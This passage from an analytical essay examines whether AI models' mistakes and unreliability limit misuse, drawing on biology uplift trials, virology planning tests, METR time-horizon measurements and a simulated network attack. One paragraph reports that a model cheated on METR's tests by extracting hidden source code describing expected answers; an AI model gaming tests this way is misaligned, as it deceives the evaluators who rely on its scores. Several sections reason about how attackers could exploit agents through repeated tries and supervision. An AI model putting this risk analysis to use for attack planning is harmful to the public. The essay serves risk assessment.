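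In most comparisons, the models alone scored even higher than novices using them. On a molecular biology test, the models alone scored 0.492 and the novices using models scored 0.253. On LAB-Bench, a test of biological research skills, the scores were 0.605 and 0.422.

A small calculation shows how much the users lost. Let $a$ be the model's accuracy alone, $k$ the share of its right answers that the user keeps, and $g$ the share of its wrong answers that the user replaces with right ones. The accuracy of the two together is

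$$h = ak + (1-a)g$$

On the molecular biology test, $h$ is 0.253 and $a$ is 0.492. If the users corrected none of the model's mistakes ($g = 0$), they kept only about 51% of its right answers. If they corrected some, they kept even fewer of the right ones. On LAB-Bench they kept at most 70%. The calculation assumes that the model gave the users the same answers as it gave when tested alone. It may not have, since a novice's questions leave things out, but a badly put question is also a mistake by the user.

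About 83% of participants tried to verify what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. But checking doesn't help much if the person can't tell which answer is right. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better. Participants were also overconfident. When they said they were 100% confident, those with AI averaged a score of about 0.45 and those without it about 0.35.

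On one set of tasks, the very hard short questions of Humanity's Last Exam, novices with AI outperformed the models alone. The novices scored 0.278, while the models averaged 0.107 and the best of them reached 0.211. A few participants had found questions from this test posted in full online, which may explain part of the novices' advantage. AI made no clear difference on another task, a long virology problem. The researchers had given both groups the key scientific paper, which left the AI less to contribute.

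The gap between novices and models means that part of the protection in this study came from the users. Users could remove that protection without any improvement in AI by learning to ask better questions or to copy the model's answer unchanged. Those who copied the answer would also copy its mistakes, which matter more in a 20-step plan than in a test with independent questions.

In Anthropic's trial of virology protocols, by contrast, biologists with Mythos Preview did about as well as the model alone, averaging 4.3 critical failures compared with its 4.0. The biologists had PhDs in biology, whereas the ten people who answered Zhang and colleagues' written questions had backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy. Most of them earned an hourly wage with no bonus for good answers, and a determined attacker would probably try harder.

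Skill in using an AI can also come from a partner. In a defensive exercise, Anthropic paired six biologists with specialists in language models and asked them to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the three teams whose biologist was a generalist outscored all three teams that had an expert in plant disease. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five teams, the plant experts did slightly better, but graders couldn't reliably tell which plans were theirs. Generalists with this kind of help may therefore do about as well as specialists, at least when the task is to write a document.

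### From a flawed plan to a failed attack

Even if every plan contains a fatal mistake, an attack could still succeed, because attackers don't have to carry out their first draft exactly as written. Participants in these trials had a few days at most and did not intend to use what they wrote. A real attacker could take months, show the plan to other people and start again.

Revising a flawed plan helps only people who can find its mistakes. Suppose a plan has four fatal flaws and its author has the same independent chance $c$ of catching and repairing each one. The plan becomes sound only if all four are repaired, which happens with probability $c^4$. An expert who repairs 80% of flaws ends up with a sound plan 41% of the time, while a novice who repairs 20% does so less than once in 600 attempts. If a better AI leaves only two flaws in the plan, the expert's chance rises to 64% and the novice's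 to 4%.

Three rounds of revision would raise the novice's chance with four flaws from 0.16% to about 6% if each round gave a fresh chance of noticing each flaw. The real gain would probably be smaller, because someone who lacks the knowledge to see that a figure is wrong in one round will usually still lack it in the next, and an AI asked to review its own plan may repeat the error. Testers of Mythos 5 found that the model often recovered poorly even when they told it what was wrong. Anthropic does expect that better software around the model and better instructions could reduce some flaws, such as invented citations and forgotten constraints.

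Anthropic reports that the specialists who tested Mythos Preview consistently built largely feasible scenarios, while the ten biologists without that background did not. This suggests that the biologists lacked knowledge that an excellent AI could in principle supply, which supports the claim that the AI's faults were holding them back. It also means that those faults do little to stop experts. The company assumes that experts can find credible routes to catastrophe without AI, so for them the model mainly saves time. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* similarly found that OpenAI's model meaningfully helped the biosecurity organisation's own experts but still needed human judgement.

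A flaw may also protect better than a refusal. Zhang and colleagues argue that a refusal prompts determined users to look elsewhere, while a plausible wrong answer raises their confidence and leads them to pursue an approach that won't work. This is a good reason to take hidden mistakes seriously as an accidental barrier, but they protect only while the user believes the answer, and only if the flaws that graders call fatal really are. Anthropic acknowledges that it couldn't test Mythos 5's biological designs in practice, so a supposedly fatal flaw might not stop a design from working, and a step that every grader approved might fail.

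Scores for written plans also don't measure most of what an attack requires. The participants didn't have to obtain materials, handle them competently or avoid attracting attention. Anthropic stresses that a perfect score for the virology protocol would still leave a significant gap between having the document and achieving the result, because the procedure is difficult even for experts. High scores therefore overstate the danger from people who can't do the practical work. Flaws in a plan can also seem more protective than they are, because a fatal mistake prevents an attack only if the planner could have carried out a sound plan.

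## Wrong advice in laboratory trials

A laboratory trial shows what people can do with an AI's advice when they have to carry it out, whereas graders reading a written plan can only estimate whether it would work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial so far, which the research non-profit Active Site ran in Massachusetts from June to August 2025.

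The 153 participants were novices, mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone worked without guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions on harmless tasks that stand in for steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. Each task came with a goal but no instructions, so participants had to find a method, work out how to use the equipment and pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked, and the staff who assessed their samples didn't know who had used AI.

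The AI group could use any model that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic offered at the time, such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. The models ran without safety classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous requests. The tasks were also harmless, so refusals are unlikely to explain why the AI group didn't do better.

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
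| Keeping human cells alive (cell culture) | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Assembling pieces of DNA (cloning) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring an amount of RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks: cell culture, cloning and virus production | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The last row shows the main outcome, which the researchers had specified in advance. Four people with AI and five without it completed all three core tasks (P = 0.759). If AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to the AI group would occur about three times in four.

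### What so few successes can show

The trial had too few successes to rule out a useful effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, and a survey of experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. The actual rates were near 6%, so two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore about equally consistent with AI preventing three-quarters of successes and with AI more than doubling them.

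If AI doubled the odds of success, the success rate would rise from the internet group's 6.6% to about 12%. That increase would matter to anyone worried about biological weapons, but the researchers calculate that a trial like theirs would detect it only 36% of the time.

The researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. They devised this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than a planned comparison, and it is better evidence against a very large effect than for a small one. Zhang and colleagues, whose novices used AI models of about the same generation, found a much larger gain on computer-based biology questions.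 The two measures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that AI helped much less with laboratory work than with the questions.

Cell culture provides the best evidence that AI helped with a particular task. In the AI group 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% in the comparison group, a difference that just missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5% (P = 0.025). Both P values come from one-sided tests, which checked only whether the AI group did better, with no correction for testing several tasks, so neither is strong evidence alone. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner and in fewer attempts.

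People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after the pipetting exercise into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on every step except the last step of cloning. Someone who gets further in eight weeks might finish in sixteen, or might stay stuck at a step where the AI's advice is no use.

The successes also clustered in a few people. If success at cloning and virus production were independent, about four participants would have managed both, but nine managed both of those and cell culture. The numbers are small, but the average novice's performance is probably a poor predictor of what the most able novices can do, with or without AI.

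### Where the cloning task went wrong

During the trial, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with AI became less convinced that it did. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Participants who used AI more didn't do better at cell culture, though this may be because those who were struggling asked more questions.

The models failed most clearly at cloning, in which participants had to assemble two specified plasmids (small rings of DNA) from a bank of fragments. Hong and colleagues report that the models frequently produced incorrect sequences and reagents. Participants with AI first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but requested the right ones at about the same rate. They could get usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, which follows a widely documented routine, whereas cloning required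 the models to work out an answer for particular sequences.

METR (2026), an AI evaluation organisation whose researcher Luca Righetti helped lead the trial, asks how anyone can go through hundreds of pages of conversation to find where the models gave wrong advice. Researchers at SecureBio and RAND have since done this for part of the trial by reading participants' conversations with the models and reconstructing their timelines from the study's records (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*).

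In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested cloning materials had requested the right ones. Only 12 of them went on to make both plasmids, so most failures seemed to come from the hands-on work. But many people had requested several fragments, only some of which were right, so Rodriguez and colleagues checked laboratory notebooks to see which fragments each person had used in their final attempt.

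| Cloning task, AI group | People |
|---|---|
| Entered the trial | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right fragments in their final attempt | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

By this count, 31 people ended with a combination that could not have worked, however skilled they were. Of the 29 people with a sound combination, 17 failed and 12 (41%) succeeded. The original count had implied a success rate of about 21% at the bench.

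These figures give a rough estimate of how many successes each obstacle prevented. If all 60 people had used a sound combination and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. If the choices had stayed the same but everyone with a sound combination had done the lab work perfectly, 29 would have succeeded. Wrong choices and poor lab skills therefore seem to have prevented similar numbers of successes. The figure of 25 is probably too high, because people who chose well may also have been better at lab work. Rodriguez and colleagues treat 41% as an upper limit on the hands-on success rate, and conclude that the models' mistakes may explain part of the trial's low uplift.

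Some of the wrong choices may have been the participants' own mistakes, but the models did frequently give incorrect advice in the conversations. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, the models of mid-2025 made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and handled badly written prompts much worse. Better models may therefore compensate for some of the user's incompetence as well as making fewer errors themselves.

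This is the most direct evidence that an AI's errors stopped novices from completing laboratory work. It also indicates that this protection lasted about a year. However, better models should help most with choosing fragments, because that step is purely computational. The reanalysis gives less reason to expect the same improvement in steps that depend on touch and sight.

The cloning task also shows that a novice may be unable to fix a failure that is easy to see, because they still have to find its cause. Participants could have their plasmids sequenced within a day and had unlimited attempts, yet about half of those who requested materials finished with a combination that couldn't work.

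### The red button

A different kind of wrong advice appeared in a smaller trial. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory to make harmless bacteria produce a protein. Five had only the internet, and the other five also had OpenAI's o1 model.

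Three of the five people with AI finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, four people with AI and three without it had finished, and chemical analysis confirmed the protein for three and two, respectively. If AI made no difference, chance alone would give the AI group a first-attempt lead at least this large about one time in four. Staff also helped people who were stuck, so the trial provides little evidence of how novices would manage alone. Romero-Severson and colleagues call their results consistent with uplift but don't claim to have measured it.

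The researchers' observations while preparing the trial may be more useful than the scores. They first gave volunteers a version of ChatGPT that handled video and speech, but it frequently told people to press a red button on equipment that had none. Simply switching to o1 seemed to remove this accidental barrier, though volunteers complained that its long answers slowed them down.

Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest that a deliberate barrier could work at the same point, with models refusing to give specific instructions for operating common laboratory equipment. These refusals would also inconvenience students who need to use an unfamiliar centrifuge, and they would do little to stop someone who could find the manufacturer's video.

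### Separating bad advice from unskilled hands

In both trials, the participants who used AI were novices, so they could have failed because the AI's advice was wrong or because they lacked laboratory skill. A better test would vary the quality of the advice and the skill of the participants separately.

| | Novices | Trained biologists |
|---|---|---|
| Advice from an AI | The existing trials | Failure points to the advice |
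| Instructions checked by experts | Failure points to a lack of skill | Shows whether the task is feasible |

If novices with expert-checked instructions succeeded far more often than novices with AI, wrong advice would be the main barrier. If the novices with checked instructions did no better, but biologists following the AI's advice succeeded, lack of skill would be the main barrier. The biologists would have to follow the advice even where they could see it was wrong, because otherwise they would correct mistakes that a novice would miss.

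Repeating the original trial with 2026 models would be a simpler but less decisive test. In the first trial, 16% of the AI group succeeded at cloning. If a newer model led everyone who requested materials to a sound combination, and nothing else changed, the rate would rise to about 32% at most. If the rate stayed near 16% even though the advice was correct, lack of skill would explain the failures better than wrong advice. A rate well above 32% would suggest that the model was also helping with the lab work itself, or getting more people to start. People may also have become better at using AI since 2025, which would complicate the comparison.

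METR reports that the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, similar to leading biology benchmarks, and took a team of four more than a year. As of late November 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models. The newer evidence comes from tests of the models themselves. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) find that recent models have improved most on difficult tasks that researchers consider relevant to real risks, while many older tasks no longer distinguish between models.

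Two of the newer tests come closer to laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) introduces 100 routine tasks in which AI agents interpret raw experimental data. The company points out that laboratory work involves failed experiments and ambiguous images, which tests built from the polished figures in scientific papers may miss. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes a test of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow OpenAI's newer model can carry out by itself. Such tests can show whether the advice has improved, but simulations leave out human mistakes such as dropping a sample or contaminating a dish.

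### Is inexperience much of a safeguard?

Even with better advice, novices would still lack manual skill, and people disagree about how long that would hold them back. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue on behalf of SecureBio that inexperience is a weak safeguard. They object that people use "tacit knowledge" for everything from handling a pipette to diagnosing an undocumented failure. They estimate that a person can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, learn to run a whole protocol in order and on time in weeks to months, and learn to diagnose unfamiliar failures in years.

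Jia and colleagues say that critics treat all of this as one barrier, which makes it look higher than it is. Universities in the United States award over 130,000 degrees in biology and biomedical science a year, and about 7,500 students a year enter an international competition in engineering biological systems. Jia and colleagues conclude that a broad range of non-experts could learn basic laboratory skills. They also argue that many procedures tolerate a fair amount of clumsiness, so novices don't need to do everything well. They write, in a passage that Turner (2026) quotes in *October 2026 links*, that learning the basics doesn't make someone ready to develop a weapon, but that the simplest paths to harm require less sophistication than people imagine.

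The Active Site trial gives this view some support. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be difficult because people usually learn sterile technique and how to judge the health of cells from a mentor, but 55% of novices with only the internet managed it within eight weeks. Only 18% of the same group succeeded at cloning, where they could choose the fragments on a computer.

The trial also provides the strongest evidence for the opposing view. Active Site supplied a fully equipped laboratory and every material, and allowed unlimited attempts at harmless tasks with well-documented methods. It also simplified cloning and didn't require participants to use the product of one task in the next. About 94% of participants still failed to complete the three core tasks. An attacker would also have to set up the laboratory, obtain the materials and make the whole sequence work. Hong and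 colleagues suggest that demonstration may convey practical skills better than text, which would explain why participants preferred YouTube to the models.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, which Jia and colleagues cite, that much of the expertise in weapons programmes belongs to teams that have worked together and is hard to transfer on paper. On this view, someone could learn every individual technique and still lack the knowledge that a working team shares. Jia and colleagues recognise this kind of knowledge, which they call communal, but question how much of it a dangerous outcome requires.

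The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether an attack needs expert judgement, and less about how fast people learn to use a pipette. Jia and colleagues think the simplest attacks don't need it. Their critics can reply that something usually goes wrong in a long project, and that the person in charge then needs judgement that takes years to acquire. The Active Site trial can't settle this, because its participants worked on separate, standard tasks for only eight weeks. They attended for four hours a day and weren't allowed to study the techniques at home, so a determined attacker could put in much more time than they did.

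If novices can learn the practical skills in a few weeks, an AI's errors are much of what still stops them. If the work requires expert judgement, correct instructions would help them less, unless AI could also supply the judgement. Participants could already ask the models to diagnose problems from photographs, but about 40% of the AI group never uploaded one, and those who uploaded more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture. The models may have been weak or the users unpractised, and both can improve.

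### Are novices the right people to test?

Some critics object that the trials tested novices instead of trained biologists. Trained biologists can already do the practical work, so better advice might bring them closer to a weapon than it would bring a novice. Hong and colleagues note that experts can ask precise questions and judge the answers, which may be why AI systems have helped trained researchers in other studies. Experts are also less likely to be stopped by the wrong choices that ruined many cloning attempts.

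The choice of measure affects this argument, as a calculation with invented figures shows. The novice in the earlier 20-step project catches none of the AI's errors and carries out correct advice properly 90% of the time. A hypothetical expert on the same project catches and repairs 80% of the errors and carries out correct advice properly 99% of the time.

| Accuracy of the AI's advice, per step | Novice succeeds | Expert succeeds |
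|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.5% | 55% |
| 99% | 10% | 79% |

The better AI makes the novice almost seven times as likely to succeed and the expert less than one and a half times as likely, but it adds only about 8 percentage points to the novice's chances and 24 to the expert's. Most uplift studies report ratios, which can make the novice look like the greater worry even when the expert's chance of success rises by more percentage points. Estimating the number of attacks would also require knowing how many people of each kind would try.

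The case for testing novices is that they far outnumber experts, and that experts need AI less, as Anthropic's studies of written plans suggested. A trial limited to novices can measure how many more people AI makes capable of an attack, but not how much faster or more ambitious AI makes people who were already capable.

METR acknowledges that the trial examined only one kind of attacker and says studies of expert teams would be harder to run. Experts differ widely in what they can do unaided, so researchers would need either many of them or a careful way of matching them. Active Site says its method could be extended to people with more training, such as PhD students.

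Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (2026) predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift among novices. The predicted increase in risk is smaller than the increase in laboratory success, as one would expect if other obstacles stop many of the novices who become competent in the laboratory with AI's help.

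## Losing track during long tasks

In the laboratory trials, AI gave advice and people did the work. An AI agent carries out the steps itself, so its user needs less practical skill and may not look at the work until it is finished. The harm an unskilled person could do with an agent depends partly on how long the agent can work before it goes wrong.

Suppose a small firm asks an agent to rebuild a year of accounts from a folder of invoices. In the first hour, the agent misreads an exchange rate. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so by the third hour the software around it has summarized the early part of the record and dropped the instruction to leave out cancelled orders. By evening, the agent has produced a tidy tax estimate that depends on both mistakes.

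Even a small error rate per step makes most long tasks fail, and losing context makes this worse. An agent can't notice that it is breaking an instruction it has lost, and it will keep building on a false result it trusts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's original study of long tasks, attributes newer models' progress mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, combined with better reasoning and tool use. If that is right, models can do longer tasks largely because they have fewer of the faults that protect the public from misuse.

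### Time horizons

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation estimates it. For most tasks, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the work, and takes an average of the successful attempts as the task's length. An AI agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which in effect has the form

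$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/T_{50})^{\beta}}$$

Here $P(t)$ is the chance of completing a task of length $t$, $T_{50}$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person would need for the task, and agents usually finish several times faster. The horizon doesn't cover everything a person could do in two hours, because METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

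| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

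The first three rows come from an update METR (2026) published in January, before it corrected a statistical mistake that affected its measurements. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports the figures for Opus 4.6 and explains that the interval is so wide because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, which left METR with little evidence of where its abilities end. When METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January collection take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those.

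Cheating has made the measurements even harder. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR treated runs in which the model exploited flaws in the test. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software.

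METR's researchers returned to the problem in November with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presents newer evidence and concludes that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse at work that needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

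METR's tasks differ from a real attack. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* stresses limitations that METR listed for its original collection: a computer can score every task, no other agents take part, and very few tasks punish mistakes. People defending a network try to throw intruders out, and one mistake may alert them. A horizon measured on METR's tasks therefore probably overstates how long an agent could work in a defended network.

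METR's tasks are also more relevant to attacks than to ordinary jobs, because its professionals start with little background knowledge, much like an intruder in an unfamiliar network. Their times therefore resemble those of a new employee, and an experienced one would often be faster.

### Half the time or four times in five

The 50% horizon is a poor guide to how a model will do on work that has to succeed most of the time. On METR's older set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. Someone who needed it to succeed four times in five could therefore trust it with less than half an hour's work.

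Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for gaps of this kind. He supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of the task, with minutes measured in human working time. Its chance of success then decays like a radioactive substance:

$$P(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. The model also predicts the horizon $T_p$ at any other success rate $p$:

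$$\frac{T_p}{T_{50}} = \frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}$$

If an agent fails at a constant rate as it works, the longest task it can complete with 80% success is about 0.32 times as long as the longest it can complete with 50% success, because three stretches of work with an 80% chance each have about a 51% chance together. The length falls to about a seventh of the 50% figure for 90% success and a seventieth for 99%. A constant failure rate would suggest that long tasks consist of many parts, any of which can ruin the whole, and that agents seldom recover from earlier mistakes.

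Ord found that the model fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve did. The fit was worse for later AI models. The table uses METR's older set of tasks. Its GPT-5 figures come from METR, as reported by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | Any | | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
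| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 0.09 |

If Opus 4.5 failed at a constant rate throughout a task, its 80% horizon (the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time) would be about 93 minutes, more than three times the measured one. The model failed more often on short tasks than a constant rate would predict from its success on long ones.

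Ord changed his mind in February 2026, after a reanalysis of METR's data allowed the failure rate to vary over the course of a task. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts that agents are most likely to fail early and become less likely to fail as they continue. The revised model adds an exponent $k$:

$$P(t) = 2^{-(t/T_{50})^{k}}$$

A $k$ of 1 means the failure rate is constant, and a lower value means it falls over time. Most AI agents had a $k$ of about 0.6, which predicts a ratio of 0.15, while people doing the same tasks had a $k$ of about 0.37, which predicts a ratio of 0.05. A $k$ of about 0.48 would match the measured ratio for Opus 4.5. Ord expected the estimate for Opus 4.5 to be closer to the human value than other models' estimates, and was puzzled when it wasn't.

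The 80% figures may be too imprecise to settle this. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs and found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for the AIs. All three 80% horizons in the table fall within that range, where a slight change in the success rate could move the horizon by many minutes. METR's interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was also wide, from under 2 hours to more than 21.

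An agent's failure rate can fall as a task goes on even if the agent doesn't get better as it works. If some tasks are easy throughout and others are hard, the agent tends to fail the hard ones early, so the tasks it is still working on later are mostly easy. Ord pointed out in 2025 that such a mixture would produce a falling overall rate even if the rate for each task were constant.

The choice of model matters most to anyone who needs near-certain success. With a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, a constant failure rate gives a 99% horizon of about 4 minutes, while $k = 0.6$ gives 15 seconds. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Ord's revised model, but gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Ord calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain" because the data aren't enough to determine which of those two is right. An attacker who gets only one chance and can't check the agent's work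 would want 99% reliability, and may be able to rely on the agent only for very short tasks.

An attacker who can accept nine failures for each success can use an agent for much longer tasks. On the same assumptions, the agent would complete one in ten tasks at a length of 16 hours if its failure rate were constant, and at about 36 hours if $k$ were 0.6. These figures extrapolate well beyond most of METR's tasks, but they show that the 50% horizon can understate or overstate an agent's usefulness to an attacker, depending on how many failures the attacker can tolerate.

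### Accuracy and reliability

Time horizons combine what an agent can do with how consistently it does it. Rabanser and colleagues, whose measure of consistency separates the two, went on to ask whether reliability has kept pace with accuracy. They borrowed four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

- consistency, or whether repeated runs give similar results
- robustness, or whether the agent copes with reworded instructions, altered data formats and faulty tools
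- predictability, or whether its stated confidence shows when it is likely to fail
- safety, which here means only that its failures do limited damage

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. One set of 165 tasks required web browsing, working with files and multi-step reasoning. The other set had 26 simulated customer service requests to an airline, after they removed 24 with known errors. Agents ran each task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also tried five rewordings of each instruction and made tools fail a fifth of the time.

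Accuracy rose much faster than reliability over those two years. The overall reliability score, which leaves out safety, improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on the more open-ended ones. Agents often failed at tasks they had completed in another run, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Most agents coped well with broken tools, but many did worse when an instruction was reworded. Calibration improved noticeably, but on the open-ended tasks newer models were no better at telling their successes from their failures. Rabanser and colleagues caution that two sets of tasks, each run with only one kind of supporting software, cover a narrow part of what agents do.

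This accidental barrier may have weakened more than the consistency scores suggest. A task that an agent never completes gets the same consistency score as one that it always completes. If an agent's chance of success rose from 10% to 50% on every task, its consistency would fall from 0.64 to 0, though any attacker would prefer the newer agent. The scores do suggest that an agent left to work alone will keep failing at unexpected moments, which matters more to some users than to others.

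### One success or an unbroken run

Researchers summarise repeated attempts in two ways. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

$$\text{at least one success in } k \text{ tries} = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

$$\text{success in all } k \text{ tries} = p^k$$

An airline that uses an agent to handle refunds needs every refund to be right, because each error leaves a customer with the wrong amount. If the agent gets 90% of refunds right, the chance that it gets ten in a row right is only 35%. To raise that chance to 90%, the airline needs an agent that gets about 99% right. Many attackers need only one success, so an agent that breaks into just one of ten companies is good enough for them.

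The difference is greatest for mediocre agents. An agent with a 30% chance of success per try has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, but only about a six-in-a-million chance of succeeding in all ten. A business would reject such an agent, but agents can be useful to attackers long before a company would trust them to work alone, so commercial demand for dependable agents is a poor guide to when agents become dangerous.

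An attacker who can't recognise a success gains nothing from extra tries. If someone asks for ten laboratory protocols and three are sound, but they can't tell which, they still have only a 30% chance of picking a sound one.

METR's results for GPT-5 show that repeated tries at the same task are far from independent. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, so that its overall average is 50%. If it instead had a 50% chance on every task, ten independent tries would produce at least one success on 99.9% of tasks. With METR's pattern, they would do so on only 67%. The same pattern helps a business that needs every try to succeed, because the agent succeeds in all ten tries on about a third of tasks instead of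 one in a thousand.

### A simulated attack on a network

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has run agents through a simulated 32-step network attack. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Claude Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs, and a later version did so in 6 of 10.

If 30% is the true success rate and the runs are independent, ten more tries would give a 97% chance of at least one complete attack, even though a failure rate of 70% would make ordinary software useless. Completing 30% of runs already requires a low error rate per step. If all the steps were equally hard, it would take 96.3% success at each step to finish 30% of runs and 98.4% to finish 60%. Cutting the error rate per step from 3.7% to 1.6% would therefore double the number of completed attacks.

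Ten runs give only a rough idea of the true success rate. Three successes in ten are compatible with a rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and at 7% the chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries is about 50%. The later version's lead could also be luck, since a lead at least that large would occur almost one time in five if the two versions were equally good.

The average for Opus 4.6 is harder to interpret. Retrying would help if random errors stopped some runs early while others went much further, but another hundred tries might do no better if every run got stuck at about the same point.

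The simulation also left out many of the consequences of failure. It had no active defenders, and the agents weren't penalised for actions that would have set off alarms. In a monitored network, a failed run may lead the defenders to close the route that the next run would have used. If half of all failed runs ended the campaign this way, an agent with a 30% success rate would have a 46% chance of ever succeeding, however many runs the attacker attempted. The attacker could move on to other organisations, though, and an alarm at one company doesn't necessarily warn the next. The results are therefore better evidence of the danger to weakly defended networks in general than of the danger to any well-defended one.

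### Supervision and automatic checks

An attacker can supervise an agent rather than leave it to work alone. Rabanser and colleagues observe that AI coding assistants became popular despite their unreliability because a person reviews the output before it takes effect. Criminals can review output in the same way, and the operators of the 2025 espionage campaign checked their AI's results.

Supervision can make an agent much more likely to finish a long task, but how much it helps depends on how many failures the supervisor notices. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour and a constant failure rate would have a 0.4% chance of completing, on its own, a job that takes a person eight hours. A supervisor could divide the job into eight one-hour pieces, check each one and have the agent redo any that are wrong, up to five tries per piece. If the supervisor recognises every failure, the chance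 of finishing rises to 78%. If the supervisor notices only half of the failures, the chance is at most 4%, even with unlimited tries, because one unnoticed failure is enough to make the whole job fail.

Supervision can therefore make up for most of an agent's poor coherence, but only if the supervisor can tell good work from bad and the job can be divided. METR chooses tasks that can't be trivially split, such as fixing a complex system in which each repair reveals a new problem. Planning such work and keeping track of what has already failed may take nearly as much skill as doing it.

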